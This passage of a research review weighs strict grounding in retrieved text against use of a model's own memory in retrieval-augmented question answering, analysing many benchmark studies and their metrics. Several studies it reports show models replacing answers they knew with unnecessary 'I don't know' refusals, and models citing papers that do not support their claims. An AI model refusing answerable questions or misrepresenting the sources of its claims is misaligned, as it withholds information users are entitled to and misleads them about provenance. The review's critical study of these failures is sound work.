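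F1 also penalises extra information. Another HotpotQA question asks which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, a college football game, went on to win the Heisman Trophy. The answer "Billy Vessels" scored 1.00, while a correct two-sentence answer that added the year he won, 1952, scored 0.16. The settings for Gemini and Llama also limited final answers to 15 tokens, which left little room for more facts. The study is good evidence that short answers match the reference answer more closely when memory is available, but it doesn't measure how many true claims a reader receives.

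Elchafei and colleagues go further and conclude from the facet results that models mostly have the evidence they need but ignore it. They label 28.4% of the medical facets and 42.3% of the HotpotQA facets "evidence overridden". Only 7.0% and 5.8%, respectively, count as "evidence failure", meaning the retriever found nothing relevant.

A facet is labeled overridden if the retriever found apparently relevant passages, the evidence-only mode failed, and one of the other modes succeeded. A model that fills a real gap in the evidence from memory produces the same pattern. In the Sugar Bowl question, for example, the evidence-only mode declined to answer both facets and the other modes answered them correctly, so both received the label. The passages were close to the facets in topic, with similarity scores of 0.82 and 0.77. But a separate check of whether they supported the answers gave scores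 of 0.00 and 0.103, where 1 is full support. The paper describes the evidence for the second facet as insufficient.

The labels also vary by model, which retrieval can't explain. All three models answered the same medical facets with the same retriever, yet "evidence failure" accounts for 20.6% of Gemini's facets and 0.1% of Llama's. If the retriever had found nothing relevant, the figures should be about equal.

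Many of the "overridden" facets are therefore probably ones where the passages were insufficient and the model filled the gap from memory. This reading fits better with the earlier evidence, including EchoQA, that models given a passage tend to underuse their memory. It also makes the study more relevant to informativeness, because strict grounding would have lost these answers. For other facets, the passages may have been sufficient but the evidence-only model refused anyway, and the published labels don't distinguish the two cases.

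### Evolve: a small effect when the text is good

Strict grounding should do little harm if the text covers the question well. *Evolve* (Hovagimian, 2026) tested something close to this. In this system, a large "teacher" model writes and stores encyclopedia-style sections, and a small model with 2 billion parameters uses them to answer questions. The small model must use only the sections in "suppress" mode, but may add its own knowledge in "augment" mode.

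On three sets of factual questions, the two modes usually scored within about 2 points of each other. On TriviaQA, for example, they scored 82.4% and 83.4%, compared with 30.4% for the small model alone. The teacher had written text specifically for these questions, and the small model could answer few of them correctly on its own, so its memory could add little.

Hovagimian then used 250 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, because the small model already knew much of the material. The model scored 70.4% on its own. With a store that started empty and that the teacher filled as questions arrived, it scored 3.6 points lower in suppress mode and 2.0 points lower in augment mode. On a second pass, with the store already filled, the drops were 5.2 and 1.6 points.

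The difference between the modes is in the direction one would expect if strict grounding blocks useful memory, but it is small. On the first pass it equals four questions out of 250, and accuracy varied by about 2 points between runs. More than half of the initial fall in accuracy remained when the model could use its memory, so the added text itself caused some of the fall. Hovagimian found that the model was often given a correct section but misapplied it, for example by confusing too much curvature with too little in a question about short-sightedness.

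### Lost truths and omitted guesses

A shorter answer is less informative only if some of the claims it leaves out were true. In the earlier biography example, nearly all the recalled claims about the famous subject were true, but only half of those about the obscure one were.

Rayeed and colleagues found that, compared with no page, a page that mentioned neither the disease nor its family cut correct answers by 9.8 points and wrong answers by 18.8. About two thirds of the lost answers were therefore wrong, and the remaining answers were more accurate on average.

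Some of the correct answers that disappeared were probably luck. A model guessing blindly among five diseases gets one right for every four it gets wrong. If all the lost wrong answers were blind guesses, about 4.7 points of lucky correct answers would have disappeared with them, leaving a loss of about 5 points of real knowledge. This estimate is rough because the models may have been able to rule out some options, but it is far below the 28.5 points we would get by simply counting missing answers.

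The refusals that Zhou and colleagues recorded with ten irrelevant passages were split more evenly. About half were on questions that Qwen-2.5-7B could usually answer without passages, and the rest were on questions it usually got wrong.

True and false claims may not matter equally to the reader, either. An invented grade requirement could lead the student asking about admissions to waste an application. If the answer instead covers the degree and the English score and states that the material doesn't give a grade requirement, it contains fewer claims, but the student knows what to ask the university.

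## Why can ignoring memory also make answers less accurate?

A model that ignores its memory makes fewer claims, and sometimes a smaller share of them is true. This is partly due to averaging. If the recalled claims were more reliable than the retrieved ones, leaving them out necessarily lowers the precision of the whole answer. Some researchers also argue that a model barred from using its own knowledge handles the retrieved text less well, but the evidence for this is weaker than some of the papers suggest.

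### When recalled claims raise precision

Suppose an answer contains n_r claims from the retrieved text, of which a share p_r is true, and n_m claims from memory, of which a share p_m is true. The precision of the whole answer is

P = (n_r p_r + n_m p_m) / (n_r + n_m).

Strict grounding removes the recalled claims, which leaves a precision of p_r. The difference between the two is

P − p_r = [n_m / (n_r + n_m)] × (p_m − p_r).

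The fraction in square brackets is the share of the answer that came from memory, and it can't be negative. Removing the recalled claims therefore lowers precision exactly when p_m is greater than p_r.

In the biography example, p_r was 0.8 and half of each longer answer came from memory. Removing memory therefore changes precision by half the gap between p_m and p_r. For the famous subject, p_m was 0.9, so precision falls by 0.05. For the obscure subject, p_m was 0.5, so precision rises by 0.15.

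The condition requires only that memory be more accurate than the retrieved claims. If only 40% of the retrieved claims were true, even the poor memory of the obscure subject would improve the answer. The condition also applies only to the claims the model would add from memory, so a model that adds only the facts it is surest of could have a high p_m even for an obscure person.

The effect is often small. Tao and colleagues found that models took about a third of their sentences from memory when they had plenty of context. If memory is ten percentage points more reliable than the passages, using it for a third of the sentences raises precision by only about three points.

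All this assumes that p_r stays the same when the model has to ignore its memory. If the ban itself makes the retrieved claims less reliable, by an amount d, strict grounding gives the less precise answer whenever

d > [n_m / (n_r + n_m)] × (p_r − p_m).

For the obscure subject, the right-hand side is 0.15. If banning memory made one more of the ten retrieved claims false, their precision would fall to 0.70, still above the longer answer's 0.65. Two more false claims would lower it to 0.60, and strict grounding would then be less precise than the longer answer, even though the model's memory is poor. This arithmetic does not show whether banning memory actually causes such errors.

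Most of the relevant experiments require one short answer per question and measure accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. A refusal lowers accuracy but adds no false claim, so accuracy can fall without precision falling.

### False and outdated passages

When a passage is wrong or out of date, a model that must keep to the passages will repeat the error or, at best, decline to answer, even if it could have used its memory to detect the error. The harm from this restriction depends on how many errors the model would otherwise have caught.

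Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, measured how often retrieved text makes a model abandon a correct answer. The test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. Without passages, GPT-4o answered 74 of them correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Each model then answered again with three passages, which were either extracts from Wikipedia or false explanations that Llama had written in an encyclopedic tone. The Parametric Override Rate is the share of the originally correct answers that became wrong:

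POR = (right without passages, wrong with them) / (right without passages).

| False passages, out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

In one example, a model correctly answered that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, then switched to 97 billion after reading two false passages and one true one.

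GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 correct answers even when none of the passages was false (top row), and 42 when all three were. Software picked the Wikipedia extracts by matching keywords, so some may not have contained the answer. Judging by their wording, many of the wrong answers given with no false passages were probably vague replies to unhelpful passages, not false claims. Yigit-Sert rated each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive), and GPT-4o's average was 1.607 higher with three false passages than with none. Because the scale stops at 2, the average with no false passages was at most 0.393, which means at least 60% of those wrong answers must have had the lowest rating.

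The prompt also didn't ban memory. It told the models to "choose the most reliable information" if passages conflicted. The override rate therefore shows that retrieval can do harm, but not how much harm a ban on memory would add. The Parametric Suppression Rate in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* is a very similar measure and, despite its name, has the same limitation.

An override rate also leaves out the questions that retrieval helps a model to answer. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, counted both. Qwen2.5-7B could answer 18.5% of the test questions alone. Ordinary retrieval made it lose 51.2% of those and gain 8.0% of the remaining 81.5%, so the net change in accuracy was

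0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3 points.

When every question came with a passage containing the words of the answer, though not necessarily supporting it, the net gain was 4.2 points. Pandey also varied the instruction for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. It scored 12.0% when told to answer from the passages, 12.5% when told to fall back on its own knowledge if they didn't help, and 19.5% without passages. Nearly all of the drop came from adding the passages, and allowing the model to use its memory recovered only half a point.

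Larger models differ widely in how well they resist false text. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested five models on 700 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. A language model rewrote each question as a short reference article that stated the answer, then produced altered versions of the article. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "False" articles name a wrong option as the answer. The "mixed" column shows results for a collection in which about 79% of the retrieved text had been altered, sometimes harmlessly.

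| Model | No articles | Clean | False | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 74.7 |

All five models scored lower with false articles than with no articles. Qwen3-32B knew more than Opus 4.6 before seeing the articles, but its score fell far more, so knowing the right answer isn't enough to make a model disagree with a document. The prompt again neither banned the use of memory nor encouraged the models to distrust the text.

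Because of these differences, a ban on using memory can reduce accuracy more for some models than for others. Opus 4.6 evidently rejects many false articles when it isn't instructed to follow them, so that instruction would remove a useful check. Qwen3-32B rejects few, so the instruction would make little difference. The same was true of GPT-5.5 in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, where it nearly always followed a false document even without being told to. None of these experiments used text that was actually out of date, although Yang and colleagues intended the false articles to stand in for it.

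### What happens under an actual ban

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) did use a strict instruction, which required Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from three retrieved passages or reply "Not enough information". The 37 questions were about well-known subjects such as the Eiffel Tower. Accuracy fell from 83.7% when the model answered from memory to 77.6% when it was given unaltered passages.

Precision did not fall with the passages, where 88% of the answers the model gave were right, compared with 84% from memory. The model declined to answer 12.2% of the time with the passages and never from memory. For example, when asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" from memory but "Not enough information" with the passages. The four-point difference in precision means little because there were only 37 questions and the memory test used a differently worded prompt,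 but the results give no sign that the ban on using memory made the model's claims less reliable.

Fasolino also altered the passages, for example by moving the Eiffel Tower to Madrid. The model then lost 35.7% of its previously correct answers with one altered passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. Only 10.8%, 23.5% and 15.2% of all its answers, respectively, repeated an altered detail, while refusals rose to 62.9% with three altered passages. Fasolino attributes the losses to the model being allowed to rely only on the false text. That fits the results, but no version of the test let the model use its memory alongside the altered passages, so it is unknown how many correct answers memory would have preserved.

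Canedo compared strict and permissive prompts on the same irrelevant facts. Banning memory cut the average score from 0.231 to 0.005, but Canedo attributes the near-zero score to models declining to answer.

Comparing the two prompts with correct facts would be more useful, but Canedo found this impossible to measure. Only the strict prompt required a fixed answer format, and the scoring program treated the formats differently. Changing one scoring rule reversed which prompt scored higher. Canedo also retracted an earlier finding that context harms multi-step answers, because only the version with context had included the strict instruction. Fasolino's comparison between memory and clean passages has a similar mismatch.

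### Misread passages

Some text makes sense only to a reader with background knowledge. Suppose a question asks when Margaret Thatcher stopped being prime minister, and the retrieved passage says that the Iron Lady left Downing Street in 1990. To answer, a model needs to know that both refer to the same person and the same event. No instruction can remove that knowledge from the weights, but discouraging a model from using its memory might make it worse at interpreting such passages.

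Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *FaithfulRAG* that ignoring memory can make answers less accurate. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions paired with passages in which a correct name or other detail had been replaced with a wrong one, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the altered passage. They sorted errors into two types. In a memory error, which they call "over-confidence", the model gave the same answer as it had without the passage. In a misreading, which they call an "incorrect match", it picked something else from the passage that didn't answer the question.

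The table shows the percentage of answers with each type of error on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions. The opinion prompt presents the passage as a narrator's statement and asks for the narrator's view. The attribution prompt is also meant to make the model rely on the text, but is worded differently. CAD and COIECD are decoding methods, which change how the model chooses each token.

| Method | Memory errors | Misreadings | Other errors | All errors |
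|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 13.6 | 5.2 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Opinion prompt | 8.1 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 29.6 |
| Attribution prompt | 9.8 | 4.9 | 22.4 | 37.1 |
| CAD | 8.8 | 10.8 | 7.8 | 27.4 |
| COIECD | 5.7 | 17.7 | 10.7 | 34.1 |
| FaithfulRAG | 7.4 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 21.4 |

Three of the four existing methods reduced memory errors and increased misreadings. Some increase is unavoidable, because answers that no longer come from memory have to come from the passage, and models misread some passages. But misreadings also grew as a share of all answers taken from the passage, correct or misread, from about 7% with the ordinary prompt to 13% with CAD and 21% with COIECD. Either these methods made the model worse at reading passages, or the questions on which it switched from memory to the passage were harder than the rest.

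Total errors fell with the opinion prompt and CAD but rose with the other two, so pushing a model towards the passage doesn't reliably make it less accurate, even by this measure.

The measure is a poor guide to truth, because an answer that matches an altered passage is usually false. One question in the paper is what happens when a meteorite makes a planet spin faster. The supplied text describes a fictional planet whose gravity increased, and FaithfulRAG answers "Planetary gravity will become stronger", as intended. In reality, a faster spin shortens the planet's day and slightly weakens the apparent gravity at its equator. Some of the "memory errors" in the table are presumably correct answers about the real world.

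Zhang and colleagues also ran the methods on unaltered passages, which are a fairer test of whether suppressing memory lowers accuracy because a correct answer there is normally a true one. On MuSiQue, the ordinary prompt scored 84%, and the four methods in the table scored between 80.4% and 83.3%. On SQuAD, which has simpler questions about single passages, the ordinary prompt scored 95.2%, and the four methods scored between 91.1% and 96.0%. The losses were at most about four points, and the opinion prompt slightly improved the SQuAD score. A fifth method, which asks the model to play a role, scored only 38.3% on MuSiQue, mostly because the model refused to answer.

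In FaithfulRAG, the model first lists what it needs to know, then writes a short background text from memory and breaks it into facts. Software then finds the parts of the retrieved passage most similar to those facts. The model answers from these parts, checks whether they were sufficient, and consults the whole passage if they weren't. Memory helps the model find and interpret the relevant text, but the answer is still supposed to come from the passage.

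Zhang and colleagues support their explanation with ablations, experiments that remove or replace parts of a system. The full system averaged 81.9% over four datasets. The score fell by 1.1 points without the list of required knowledge and by 1.9 without the background text. It fell by 6.7 when they replaced the step that judges whether the selected parts are sufficient, and by 5.9 when they replaced the structured reasoning. When they removed both of these steps and just placed the selected parts before the passage, it fell by 22.2.

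These results show that the extra steps help, and that careful checking helps more than either step that draws on memory. They don't show that suppressing memory causes misreading, because no ablation turns only suppression on or off, and none removes all use of memory while keeping the checking. The stripped-down version scored 59.8%, below the 67.0% average for an ordinary prompt with the full passage, so changes to the prompt had large effects of their own.

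The causal claim therefore remains plausible but unproven. The best support for it is the MemoReason finding that familiarity helps models reason about a text, but the models in that study were not told to ignore their memory.

### People who share a name

A model can combine true retrieved passages into a false answer if the passages describe different people. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia. They gave older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 five short passages per name and asked for a biography "using only the provided search results".

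Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but the first date belongs to a swimmer and the second to an American football figure. The biography describes a man who never existed, yet it scored 100% on FActScore because the metric checks each fact separately and Wikipedia supports each one.

Chiang and Lee's corrected measure, D-FActScore, groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person. It matches each group to a single Wikipedia page and counts a fact as correct only if that page supports it. Human annotators checked 100 biographies from each of three models.

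| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Apparent people per text | Actual people per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama 2 almost always produced what looked like one biography, but used information about 1.7 people on average. ChatGPT's answers usually stated that two or more people shared the name. In an automatic version of the test, run on all 500 names, the much larger Llama 2 70B did hardly better than the 13B version (86.4 to 86.0).

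Every model in the study had the same strict instruction, so the results don't show whether a model with access to its memory would have known there were two Dick Hanleys. The passages came with their Wikipedia titles, which often included a label such as "Swimmer", so much of the information needed to tell the namesakes apart was already in the input. ChatGPT used it successfully under the same instruction. The mistakes look more like poor reading than missing knowledge. For obscure people, the models' memories might well have mixed up the namesakes too.

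The study is more informative about how to measure p_r. Recalled claims would have to be more than 94.8% accurate to improve Llama 2's biographies by FActScore, but only 78.4% by D-FActScore. Checking claims one at a time can therefore make the passages look more reliable than memory when they are less reliable, although recalled claims must also be checked with the stricter D-FActScore before the two can be compared.

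### A confident guess from partial evidence

Suppose a question asks where the wife of a film's director was born, and the retrieved passages name only the director. The model could stop at the director's name, or it could fill in the wife's name and birthplace from memory and get them wrong. Lathkar (2026) argues in *Anchored Confabulation* that a model is more likely to give a confident wrong answer when it has one confirmed fact than when it has none.

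Lathkar tested Claude Sonnet on 160 three-step questions, giving it ordinary retrieved passages plus zero to three of the correct intermediate facts. A program estimated each answer's confidence from its wording, treating hedges as a sign of doubt and specific names as a sign of confidence. Each question also had a fixed label showing whether a more elaborate retrieval system had answered it better than the ordinary one.

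The score is the probability that a randomly chosen question with this label gets a more confident answer than one without it. A score of 0.5 means confidence and the label are unrelated. The score rose from 0.613 with no added facts to 0.656 with one, then fell to 0.595 with two and 0.536 with three.

The score doesn't count wrong answers, so its rise doesn't necessarily mean that confident wrong answers increased, as Lathkar interprets it. The labels stayed the same however many facts the model received, so the score would rise in the same way if the added fact helped the model answer some of the labelled questions correctly and sound surer about them.

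The rise from 0.613 to 0.656 is also small. With 160 questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.045, about as large as the rise. Lathkar compared each score with 0.5 but didn't test whether the second was significantly higher than the first.

Other tests mostly failed to reproduce the peak after one added fact. On four-step questions, one added fact slightly lowered the score, from 0.672 to 0.649, although Lathkar's theory predicted a weak rise. Llama 3.1 8B showed no rise on three-step questions, and the smaller model Claude Haiku peaked after two facts instead of one. When GPT-4o searched in several rounds, so that evidence built up gradually, the score fell from 0.575 before the extra searches to 0.557 after the first.

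Even if the effect is real, it doesn't count against strict grounding, because the wrong completion comes from the model's memory. A model that followed the rule would have stopped at the missing fact. But models don't always follow it, as their guesses about moxifloxacin showed, and a reader who believes that every claim comes from the sources has less reason to doubt such a guess.

Lathkar also tried telling the model how many of the facts it had and asking it to express uncertainty about the rest. Lathkar reports a drop from 0.656 to 0.538, but the first figure is for Claude and the second is for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score without the instruction appears to have been 0.564, which would make the improvement much smaller.

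### When the argument fails

When retrieved passages are clean and complete, memory can do almost nothing to improve accuracy. With clean articles, the models that Yang and colleagues tested were right at least 98.6% of the time, so recalled claims would have to be more reliable than that to raise precision. These articles were unusually helpful because each was a rewritten test question with its answer. Still, a short, well-maintained company manual may be nearly as helpful to an assistant that answers from it.

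The argument for using memory also fails when a model's memory is unreliable, even if the passages are only moderately good. When Canedo supplied irrelevant facts and allowed models to use their own knowledge, they scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer and 0.006 on the rest. Permission to use memory doesn't help with a fact the model never learned. Supplied text raised the accuracy of Hovagimian's small model by about 50 points on specialist questions that it couldn't answer well alone.

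The same memory can be worth using with one set of passages and not with another. In the RAGStress test, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 86.7% of the time without any articles, compared with 52.2% with false articles and 99.4% with clean ones. Deciding whether to allow memory therefore requires estimating how reliable the passages are as well as how much the model knows.

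## When is it better to rely only on retrieved text?

Relying only on retrieved text makes most sense when the model has little reliable parametric knowledge of the subject, because the answer then loses little by leaving that knowledge out. It also suits readers who must check every claim, since they may have no use for a true statement without a source.

### Obscure, recent and private subjects

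ChatGPT's precision in the biographies that Min and colleagues collected fell to 16% for the most obscure people. Models could reduce the harm by leaving out what they don't know, but they seem worst at this when they know a little. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about invented works and about real but little-known ones, such as research papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models were more likely to decline questions about the invented works and to guess about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that an obscure paper leaves just enough trace in the training data to encourage guessing.

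Larger models recall more obscure facts, but newer models apparently don't recall more than older ones of the same size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 93 models and found that size explained 91% of the variation in their accuracy on such facts, while release date made no detectable difference. The paper attributes this to the fact that a model can't work out such facts from general knowledge, so its weights have to store them. One example is the year a Chinese university's hacking contest began (2014).

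A model's memory contributes almost nothing to answers about recent events. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 multi-step questions that each depend on a fact published in the previous 90 days, and it excludes widely reported events. All the models tested scored below 2% from memory and between 28.0% and 43.2% with web search.

Models don't always detect that a question is about something new. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions written from news published on 17 and 18 November 2025. Without search, GPT-5 mini scored 99% on widely known facts but only 37% on the news questions. Its score on the news questions was 83% when it could choose to search. More than half of these questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent". On the questions without one, a score for searching and then answering correctly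 fell from about 0.84 to below 0.6 for both GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast.

The case for relying only on retrieved text is clearest when the answer depends on private documents. Suppose a company accepts returns for 14 days, but its retrieved policy page doesn't mention the deadline. A model answering from memory can only give what is typical of other shops, perhaps 30 days. That sounds right to the customer, who can't easily tell that it didn't come from the company's policy.

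### When each claim needs a source

DeCLaRe Lab's *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* gives an example in which a user asks where Barack Obama was born. The retrieved passages give his date of birth, his mother's age and his move to Indonesia, but not his birthplace. A model answers "Hawaii" and cites the passage with the date. The answer is true, but DeCLaRe Lab argues that the model should have refused because the cited passage doesn't support the answer.

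This seems too strict for a casual question, but it is easier to defend for a legal brief or a treatment recommendation. A reader who follows the citation and finds no mention of Hawaii has to research the claim from scratch and has good reason to doubt the other citations.

DeCLaRe Lab built a training set called Trust-Align to teach this behaviour. It contains 19,000 questions with documents, each paired with a good and a bad response. Training GPT-4o on part of it raised the model's Trust-Score, a metric from the same lab, by 6 to 23 points on three datasets. The score combines correct answers, justified refusals and citation quality, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean readers get more true information.

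A less drastic solution is to allow "Hawaii" but label it as coming from the model's own knowledge. This keeps the information and warns the reader, but it depends on the model reporting its sources accurately. Results from LongEval, a shared evaluation exercise, suggest that even strong models can't be relied on to do so.

Each LongEval question came with ten scientific papers, some irrelevant. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which received the full papers, with two systems built on the smaller model Gemma 4 31B. One Gemma system used ordinary retrieval. The other also discarded weak passages before writing and removed unsupported citations afterwards. In the table, text similarity is the overlap in wording with a reference answer (ROUGE), and all scores run from 0 to 1.

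| System | Text similarity | Cited papers that were relevant | Claims supported by any of the ten papers | Claims supported by the cited papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ordinary retrieval | 0.132 | 0.766 | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| Gemma, with filtering and citation checks | 0.126 | 0.692 | 0.784 | 0.758 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.188 | 0.904 | 0.559 | 0.417 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.169 | 1.000 | 0.553 | 0.528 |

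GPT-5.5 nearly always cited relevant papers, but those papers supported fewer than half of its claims. Michaels and Johnson conclude that the two frontier models answered mostly from memory. If so, the models' high text similarity comes more from training than from the supplied papers, and a benchmark that measures only similarity would reward them for answering from memory.

The conclusion is plausible, but Michaels and Johnson didn't test the frontier models without the papers, which would have shown how much the models could answer from memory. An unsupported claim might also be an invention or a reasonable inference that the judge rejected. The study used only 47 questions and one judge model, and the filtering and citation checks produced no statistically significant improvement in support from the cited papers.

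### Can models follow a strict rule?

He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, tested whether models can keep to supplied information under nearly ideal conditions. They gave each model an instruction and a list of short, clear claims without duplicates or contradictions. Software then split the response into claims and compared them with the list. With C for the supplied claims and A for the claims in the answer, the test has two settings:

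- Full: A = C. The answer must include every supplied claim and add nothing, as when a user wants a biography written from a checked list of facts.
- Partial: A ⊆ C. The answer may leave claims out but may not add any, as in a summary. This is strict grounding.

In the full setting, 27.9% of GPT-4o's answers and 16.3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were perfect, so both models added or dropped at least one claim in over 70% of their answers. In the partial setting, where omissions don't count, 67.7% of GPT-4o's answers and 65.2% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were perfect.

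The 70% figure sounds worse than it is. GPT-4o's average F1, which here combines the share of its claims that were on the list with the share of the list that it included, was 90.5%. Long answers just offer many chances to slip. Suppose a model handles each claim correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. With the 50.5 claims in an average biography task, it would produce a perfect answer

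0.95^50.5 ≈ 7.5%

of the time, and with the 12.5 claims in an average task from a set of simple explanations, about 53%. GPT-4o's actual figures were 7.7% and 47.3%. A modest error rate per claim is therefore enough to explain most of the result, though that won't comfort someone who needs a biography with no errors at all.

One of the six full-setting tasks asked for deliberately false biographies, such as one crediting Oscar Wilde with discovering quantum mechanics. Claude usually refused, which counted as failure. Even without this task, only 33% of GPT-4o's answers and 20% of Claude's would be perfect. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

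He and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow the rule more closely, and called the result PIC-LM. They first trained it on examples whose responses already matched their claim lists well. Next, they randomly removed some claims from each list and had the model write a new response from the shorter list, which gave them two responses to the same instruction. The original response is better for the full list, because the new one omits claims, but the new response is better for the shortened list, because the original includes the removed claims. Training on such pairs therefore discourages both omissions and additions.

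Only one of the two pairings was used for each example. To choose it, He and colleagues calculated

s = σ([log p(y) − log p(y′)] / L),

where y is the original response, y′ is the new one, and p is the probability that a separate model assigns to the last L tokens of a response, given only the instruction. The function σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. A high s suggests that the new response lost something the instruction needed, so they kept the pairing that favours the original. Otherwise they kept the pairing that favours the new response.

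In the full setting, PIC-LM's average F1 was 91.0%, level with GPT-4o and up from 69.1% for the original Llama. In the partial setting, the share of its claims that were on the list rose from 73.6% to 93.3%. But only 52.9% of its answers in that setting were perfect, a lower share than GPT-4o's and down from 57.8% after the first stage of training.

### Clean input matters more than retrieval alone

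He and colleagues also tested whether better grounding makes answers more accurate, using ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers, such as who ruled France in 1830. When given claims from five retrieved Wikipedia passages, the original Llama included 52.5% of the correct answers and PIC-LM included 61.5%. Without passages, the original Llama included 30.9%.

This score doesn't fall when a response contains false claims, so PIC-LM can't have raised it by leaving out false claims from memory. It must have included more of the correct answers, probably because its training also penalised omissions. The result is good evidence for teaching models to use all of a retrieved text, but weak evidence about whether they should ignore their memory.

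The other main test was to name people with a given occupation born in a given place. PIC-LM raised factual precision from 65.9% to 86.0%, but this test used no retrieval. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B drafted an answer from memory, turned its claims into questions, and answered each question several times. Only claims that passed a majority vote went to the smaller model, which wrote the final answer.

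The text supplied in this test therefore came from the larger model's own memory and had been checked. The gain came from keeping to those checked claims, and unchecked search results might not have helped as much. Special training wasn't essential, since the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model Ministral scored 83.7% with the same pipeline, within the margin of error. Strict grounding is compatible with using memory if something checks the recalled claims before the model writes its answer.

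He and colleagues acknowledge that always putting the supplied text above the model's knowledge is "an extreme stance" that won't suit every use.

### When the asker chooses the source

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, leave the choice to the person asking. They tested three instructions on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models:

- Context-Exclusive: use only the passages, and say "I don't know" if they don't help.
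- Context-First: use the passages, and fall back on memory if none is relevant.
- Memory-First: use memory, and turn to the passages if unsure.

The expected answer depends on the instruction. If a passage contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, the Context-Exclusive rule requires the model to repeat the passage, even if it is false, while the Memory-First rule requires it to answer from that knowledge. The scores therefore measure whether the model followed the instruction.

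Restricting models to the retrieved passages raised accuracy by up to 23 points when the passages differed from the model's memory. It lowered accuracy by up to 17 points when one of the passages contained the correct answer and the model already knew it. Wu and colleagues read samples of the correct answers lost in the second case and found that "I don't know" had replaced between 52% and 98% of them, depending on the model and dataset. These refusals were unnecessary because the answer was always in the input.

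When passages conflicted with memory, the Context-Exclusive rule also had opposite effects on different models, raising Qwen's accuracy by nearly 20 points and lowering Llama's by up to 10. No model gave the expected answer to more than half of the questions under every combination of instruction and passages, so letting users choose the source is only useful if the model can follow that choice.

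### Frontier models with and without search

Comparing a model with and without search shows how much retrieved text adds to the model's parametric knowledge. It doesn't directly test strict grounding, because a model that searches can still use that knowledge.

Fan and colleagues asked models for detailed, cited answers in four fields and let them answer follow-up questions. The table gives the percentage of claims that failed a check, except for coding, where it gives the percentage of responses with at least one invented package or function.

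| Field | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Coding | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search roughly halved Opus 4.5's error rate overall, but slightly increased its error rate for coding and GPT-5.2's for law. A claim counts as an error if its citation doesn't exist or doesn't support it, even if the claim is true, so the error rates without search overstate how often the models were wrong. Search was better at fixing missing sources than misreported ones. On research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's rate of bad references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of its claims.

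How much search helps depends heavily on what the questions are about. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers, GPT-5-thinking scored 55% without browsing (Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*) and 95.1% with search (Fan and colleagues). On the expert-level questions in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), search raised the scores of five frontier models by only 1.5 to 5.2 points.

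Whether to rely only on retrieved text also depends on the search tool. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search, but only 41.0% with the search service Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B improved with all three tools. So a mediocre search tool that helps a model with little knowledge can still harm one that knows more.

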